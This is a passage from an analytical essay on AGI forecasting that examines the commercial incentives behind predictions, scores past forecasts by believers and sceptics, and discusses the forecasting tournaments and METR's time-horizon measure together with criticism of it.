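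A forecast that ten times more computing power will produce a much better model helps an AI company raise the money to buy that power. This makes the sales pitch an unusual charge, because the more the pitch succeeds, the more accurate the forecast becomes. But money can't buy something impossible, and promises can backfire. Bender (2026) recounts how American funding for AI fell after a 1966 report on machine translation, and British funding after the Lighthill report of 1973, because great enthusiasm had led to disappointing results.

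In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why AGI has held investors' attention longer than most promises. Ordinary hype creates the impression that an opportunity is about to close, and it fades when the product disappoints. Deep hype, as he calls it, promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check it in the present. A vaguely defined technology that might do anything can also appeal to scientists, generals and investors at once and survive the failure of any one use, unlike a narrowly defined product such as insulin, which either works or doesn't. Such promises suit venture capitalists, because a few enormous successes can pay for all their losses.

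This description fits Kurzweil's 2045 better than the forecasts of 2026. An executive who promises AGI in two or three years isn't protected by a distant date, and investors will notice if AGI doesn't arrive. Belsunces Gonçalves illustrates a theory with public statements, which don't show how much of the investment came from belief in AGI and how much from the hope of selling useful software.

Barkett compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about a thousand words, and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long. He finds the same four moves in both:

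- The author denies being a prophet and then predicts the future of civilisation.
- He presents AGI as the next stage of history, not as something that particular people have chosen to build.
- He admits that there are risks, but fits them into an optimistic story.
- He implies that companies like his are indispensable without describing them as businesses.

Competitors would normally try to sound different, so Barkett concludes that the similarity comes at least partly from the companies' shared position. That is plausible, but he compared only two essays, both by heads of AI companies. If enthusiasts with nothing to sell make the same moves, the moves are common to optimistic writing about technology in general. The third move is also hard to avoid. A chief executive who left out the risks would look reckless, but one who mentions them counts as absorbing criticism, so the analysis can't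 separate an honest admission from a tactical one. Barkett asks who gets to define the future, not whether the predictions are accurate, and his worry that voters have no say would remain even if Altman and Amodei were right about everything.

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the angriest version of the argument in his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He claims that executives use the prospect of superintelligence to make themselves look indispensable, attract capital and escape democratic control. A date five to twenty years away is ideal for this, he argues, because it is close enough to justify investing now and far enough off to postpone accountability. He also argues that calling AGI inevitable discourages people from asking whether anyone should build it. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that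 the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

O'Sullivan's best evidence comes from OpenAI in November 2023, when the non-profit board fired Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and within days he was back and most of the board had gone. O'Sullivan infers that people at OpenAI set aside the mission of protecting humanity as soon as it conflicted with money. But the board had said little about danger, so staff could have believed in the mission and still thought the board was wrong. The episode is better evidence that a company's safety structure may not restrain it than that its employees were insincere.

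He also argues that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant surveillance and moderators who have to view violent material. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments don't apply to government, where the distraction could still be real because regulators have limited time.

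The usual reply to the charge is that many of the people giving warnings have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google before he began to speak freely, and Yoshua Bengio is a university professor. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not enforce the condition. The belief is also older than the business. Good made his argument in 1965, and the Singularitarians of 2000 could barely pay for a mailing list. Commercial interest therefore can't explain where the idea came from, though it may well explain how far it has spread.

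A statement deserves more weight when the speaker gives something up to make it. To use invented figures, suppose an outsider gives near-term AGI a 20% chance. A chief executive who needs investors might have a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is, and an 80% chance if it isn't. The announcement should raise the outsider's estimate only to about 22%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that an employee would give up a fortune to warn the public if AGI is near, and a 1% chance if it isn't. That warning should raise the estimate from 20% to about 56%. This second estimate is too high if the employee took the job because of a prior belief in AGI, since such a person might make the same sacrifice whether or not AGI is near.

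People who own no shares can also have a financial stake. Non-profits that warn about AI need donors, and authors on both sides sell books and newsletters. O'Sullivan concedes that the abstract work on superintelligence clarified questions about control that later proved useful, and he says his case for democratic control doesn't depend on whether AGI arrives. His argument gives readers good reason to ignore an executive's confidence and look at the evidence the executive offers. Much of the evidence for Anthropic's claims about faster progress is still redacted.

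## How the predictions have fared, and what changes minds

Once a forecast's date has passed, the forecaster's motives matter much less, because anyone can check what happened. A fair comparison of believers and sceptics counts a forecast from either side only if it was published in advance, had a date and was specific enough to check. A claim that AI will never do something also counts, because one success refutes it. These criteria exclude both "AGI is coming sooner than people think" and "deep learning is hitting a wall".

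### Sixty years of dates

In 1965, the year of Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man could do. He was badly wrong. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That did happen, but it took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

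Good's guess of 1978 and Yudkowsky's of 2021 were also wrong. Vinge gave two deadlines in one paper. In the opening summary, he predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Philosophy Portal's *Technological Singularity as Idea* (2025) counts this as a miss because 2023 passed without that happening. Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030, and that deadline has not yet passed.

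In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who had tested whether such forecasts reflected a wish for immortality, also checked whether the dates were informative. Of the 95 dated predictions of human-level AI they examined, more than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were similar to other people's, and predictions that had already failed were similar to those still open. A listener could therefore learn very little from a forecast of "about twenty years". The predictions weren't a random sample, though, and people who expect AI soon are probably more likely to say so in print.

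Shane Legg is an exception to this pattern because he has not kept moving his date back, though he may still be wrong. In 2011 he gave human-level AI an even chance by 2028, and fifteen years later he gave his "minimal AGI" a 65% chance before 2028.

Ray Kurzweil made so many predictions for specific dates that people can calculate a success rate, but the rate depends on who grades them. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made in 1999 about the year 2009 and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. When Armstrong recruited volunteers to grade a sample, they judged only about 42% true or mostly true. Volunteers later gave his predictions for 2019 a much lower score, about a quarter. He wrongly predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Speech recognition software existed by then, but most people still typed.

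Kurzweil's prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 looks much better. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat by text for five minutes with a person and a machine. When told to play a particular character, GPT-4.5 convinced the judges that it was the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet on the question with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews, so he hasn't won yet.

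### Forecasts since 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", is the best-known successful forecast by a recent believer, and Williams thinks it held up surprisingly well. More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo anticipated training runs costing $100 million, models that reason through intermediate steps, and American controls on chip exports to China. He was less accurate about society, where he expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories. This has happened much less than he predicted.

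The deadline for Leopold Aschenbrenner's main forecast in *Situational Awareness*, AGI by 2027, is still a year away. He was right that spending on data centres would soar, and that engineers would teach models to reason at length and use computers. But he expected open models, which anyone can download, to fall far behind because leading American companies would keep their methods secret. The best Chinese open models are only some months behind. This error matters for his policy proposals because he wanted the government to guard those secrets on the assumption that they would give America a lasting lead.

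*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it makes many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their forecasts with what happened. They had expected the top score on a benchmark of real software problems to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Overall, they estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but they used the less flattering of two averages as their headline figure.

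The scenario's year of runaway progress, 2027, runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that year's events would fall 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected the growth of computing power and staff to slow.

They soon moved it earlier again. One of their milestones is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo gave it an even chance of arriving by late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved that date to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier.

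The largest revision came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a company would be able to replace its whole research staff with AI in 2027. They put the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

They relied more on METR's report than on any other evidence. METR's figures were a speed-up of 1.9 times, with about 80% of the increase due to AI. These imply that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. The model had therefore badly underestimated the speed-up.

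This relies heavily on one estimate. METR said a figure as low as 1.3 would not surprise it, and with that figure the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, found the report a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. Anthropic has apparently doubled its speed of progress without running short of computing power for experiments, which is evidence against some economists' view that such a shortage would limit progress early. It could still do so later, once AI has made labour abundant and chips are the only scarce input.

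Company leaders have a worse record than the scenario writers. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In 2020 he thought AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, and in 2024 he expected it to be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Fourteen months later Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code. The forecast seems to have narrowly missed even at Anthropic, and it missed by much more in the rest of the economy.

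Sceptics have more often been wrong about particular tasks. In January 2022 Yann LeCun said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year chatbots were answering such questions correctly. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, who had given ChatGPT a D on his midterm exam, bet that no AI would earn A's on five of six such exams by 2029. GPT-4 got an A that March, and Caplan admitted he would probably lose the bet.

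Gary Marcus's article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" came out in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. He gave no date, so it doesn't strictly count as a failed forecast, but the same kind of system has improved so much since then that the claim is hard to defend. Marcus has done better with dated predictions. On 1 January 2025 he predicted that there would be no AGI that year, and by most definitions he was right.

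### A tournament for both sides

Famous predictions are a poor sample, because people remember the most spectacular successes and failures. A tournament avoids this by having everyone answer the same questions in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

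According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. The organisers next merged the two kinds of group, and participants argued again before submitting new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise. The organisers paid bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

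By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
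| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Neither group expected this, but the specialists deserve more credit because they gave it about 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four rows gives the specialists an advantage of about 65 to one. That figure greatly overstates their advantage, because the four results had much the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models.

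Superforecasters had also underestimated AI in an earlier contest. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked them to predict AI's best score on the MATH benchmark a year later. They expected about 13%, but the actual score was 50%. In his next contest they guessed too low again, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts guessed even lower. Experts therefore did better than superforecasters in one contest and worse in another.

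Across all 38 questions in the 2022 tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a program that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the recent trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the program that extended the trend.

Some AI forecasts have instead been too high. Progress on one software benchmark was slower than *AI 2027* predicted, and respondents to a survey about 2025 also overestimated it. They expected the top score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. According to a review of an earlier tournament for Open Philanthropy, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, academic publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. One of the computing measures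 was a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, so the error on that measure is weak evidence about AI.

Forecasters do not consistently underestimate technological progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024 and the specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Another test will come in 2030, when the tournament's organisers can check whether Nick Bostrom has said that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI specialists 9%, though *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* shows that only five specialists answered.

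### A gold medal is not a new economy

Believers have predicted AI capabilities better than many of their critics have, as Williams says, but that doesn't confirm their forecasts about society. The economists surveyed in 2025 and 2026 expected about as much progress in AI as the AI experts did, but fairly ordinary economic growth. An AI winning gold at the Olympiad fits the economists' view as well as it fits the singularitarians'.

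Forecasters have often been right about what AI would be able to do but wrong about how it would affect people. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become very good at reading many kinds of scan. But radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors and carry legal responsibility, and in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places.

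Economic effects have not always come more slowly than expected, though. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that forecasters in the survey about 2025 underestimated the combined revenue of companies building AGI by about half. But a company can make a lot of money by selling a useful tool, so this revenue fits the economists' view as well. The most radical forecasts of social change mostly concern future dates, so few can be scored yet.

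### How METR measures time horizons

Many benchmarks stop being useful when models get nearly everything right. METR's time horizon avoids this for longer by measuring the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes over it. METR calculates a model's time horizon in five steps:

1. It collects tasks, mostly in software and AI research, that take people anything from seconds to more than eight hours.
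2. It pays skilled people to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks it hasn't timed, it estimates.
3. It runs the AI model on the tasks and records how often it succeeds.
4. It fits the curve *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person takes, and *β* is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.
5. It reads off *h*, the length at which *p* is one half. This is the 50% time horizon.

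If *h* is 60 minutes and *β* is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one. These figures roughly match Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR introduced the measure in March 2025. A model with a one-hour horizon may work for only a few minutes, and it cannot necessarily do every job that takes a person an hour.

The first four rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks, and the last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

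| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but they estimated that it had recently been doubling about every 3.6 months.

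Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March she considered this much too low, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, so she may have been too quick to reject it, though METR changed the tasks in the meantime and the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

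### What critics say about the measure

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who had earlier tested GPT-3 with the story about grape juice, argued in 2025 that nobody should use METR's graph to predict what future AI can do. How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. People recognise a friend's face instantly and take minutes over a long division, but for early computers division was easy and recognising faces was hard. A trend in software tasks may also not hold for other work, and a system that fails half the time is of little use for many jobs.

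Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, objected to how METR timed people. METR recruited a fairly small group, partly through its own contacts, and paid them by the hour, which gave them some reason to be slow. It also had to estimate many of the longest times. Witkin concluded that the graph should not change anyone's views.

METR reports that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. But errors in the human times affect the length of the horizon more than its growth rate. If every human time were three times too long, the correct horizons would be a third of the published ones, and the doubling time would stay the same. At one doubling every four months, AI would reach any given horizon about six months later.

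In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this by redoing the analysis with more uncertainty about the human times. A plausible systematic error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The doubling time could change more if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, who would have finished faster than typical professionals. The published data don't show whether this happened. Witkin's criticisms are a good reason to distrust any particular horizon, but they don't justify his conclusion that the graph has no value.

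The objection about other kinds of work is harder to answer. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from METR's measure with OpenAI and Google data on tasks their own staff had given to AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimate for the same model was 33 times the OpenAI horizon and 41 times the Google horizon. For the best model of September 2026, he calculated a horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmark scores. This was 133 times the OpenAI figure, which implies an OpenAI horizon of about 12 minutes.

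A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons for real work were lengthening as fast as METR's, they would be less than two years behind. But Naam found that OpenAI's horizons grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October. The data cover only four months at one company, and some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Anthropic could settle part of the question by publishing similar figures.

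METR has also started testing judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results support Marcus and Davis on how far the trend extends, though it has lasted longer than many sceptics expected.

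### Arguments that changed few minds

The organisers of the 2022 tournament also wanted to know whether participants could persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. After four months of discussion, with money offered for persuading others, hardly anyone had changed their mind.

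Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially about events too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

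Some participants gave more ordinary reasons. They had to argue in written comments, feedback could take more than a week, and other people's notes were hard to follow. The superforecasters also had little reason to defer to specialists they didn't consider better informed. One of them, Peter McCluskey, was more concerned about AI than most. Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* quotes him as thinking he knew as much about AI risk as any specialist he dealt with.

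The institute tried again with a smaller group and published the results in March 2024. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and had them work through their disagreement for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to arguments they had heard.

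They agreed much more about the distant future. Over a thousand years, the sceptics gave some very bad outcome from AI about a 30% chance and the worried group about 40%. Williams's distinction applies here too, since both groups could imagine AI going badly wrong but disagreed about how soon. They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer, but found none that would close more than a small part of the gap.

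### What does seem to move people

Seeing what AI can do seems to change minds the most. The conference authors brought their forecast for HLMI forward by thirteen years in the first survey after ChatGPT, and most of the recent rise in Americans' concern came within months of its release. Caplan changed his mind after grading an exam taken by an AI. In April 2026 Kokotajlo was so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. He estimated that time horizons double every four months, so that change alone brought his date forward by about six months.

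Using AI isn't enough to change people's minds about it. Millions of Americans used chatbots between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026, yet on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public's average rating of AI's importance in 2040 hardly changed. Superforecasters changed their views most. In 2025 the largest group of them expected AI to matter about as much as credit cards, and nine months later the largest group compared it with electricity. They probably used the same chatbots as everyone else, but they also make a habit of checking their forecasts against events. People who have never predicted what a model would be able to do can't learn from a wrong prediction when it does more.

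The standing of the people giving warnings probably matters too, though the evidence is mostly circumstantial. Bostrom's Oxford post and Hinton's Nobel Prize gave journalists and politicians a respectable reason to discuss the subject. Few experiments isolate this effect for AI. Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about it, but their experiments tested the message and not its author.

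It is hard to tell how much an argument's vocabulary persuades researchers and how much its author's status does. In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns gave 28 machine-learning researchers a selection of essays on AI risk. The researchers preferred technical essays, mostly written by other machine-learning researchers, to more philosophical ones. They may have liked the language, or trusted authors who resembled them. MIRI's change of name in 2013 suggests that its staff believed words mattered. To separate the two effects, someone could give researchers the same argument in technical and philosophical language, with and without a famous name attached.

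*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety concepts were also the least worried about catastrophe. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and some experts may have skipped the literature because they found its premises implausible, so the finding doesn't show that teaching experts the concepts would make them more worried.

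Insularity could explain why both sides kept their views in the tournament. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruist meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many of them had friends who shared their views. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates, which suggests that some of the most worried people had lost touch with outside opinion. Yet the specialists forecast AI's progress better than the superforecasters did, so a close group can notice something early even if it misjudges how convincing others will find it.

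### When the forecast becomes a cause

Unlike a forecast in a tournament, a forecast in public life can affect the result. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) distinguishes the technological singularity from a "social singularity", in which the expectation that such a threshold is near disrupts society before anyone reaches it. He compares it with a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money.

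To qualify, people's reactions have to become powerful enough to redirect how companies build AI, how others use it or how governments control it. Protest or delay is not enough. Jedlička imagines one political bloc of AI entrepreneurs and workers whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, and another of people who have lost jobs or independence to AI. The conflict between them could stop AI development, and the prediction of a technological singularity would then have kept itself from coming true. Or one side could lose and development could continue.

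He persuasively criticises scenarios in which people lose control to AI gradually and hardly resist, since workers have often fought new machines, as the English weavers and framework knitters known as Luddites did from 1811. He is less clear about how to recognise a social singularity. He doesn't specify how much redirection is enough, and he says the timing is hard to predict, so his idea doesn't yet count as a forecast under the scoring rule.

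Believers' forecasts have already affected AI in a smaller way, by helping to speed up its development. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they feared what Google might build, and OpenAI's models set off much of the present race. In 2026 the same fear led Amodei to propose a compulsory wait between generations of models, so the forecasts may yet slow development too.

Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace human researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much, but they published the forecast partly to persuade people to slow it. This makes the forecast harder to grade. If Congress or the companies slow development and AI still can't replace researchers by the end of 2027, the forecasters can say that the warning worked, and sceptics can say that it wouldn't have happened anyway. The dispute would be easier to settle if both sides published,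 before any deliberate slowdown, what they expect with one and without one.
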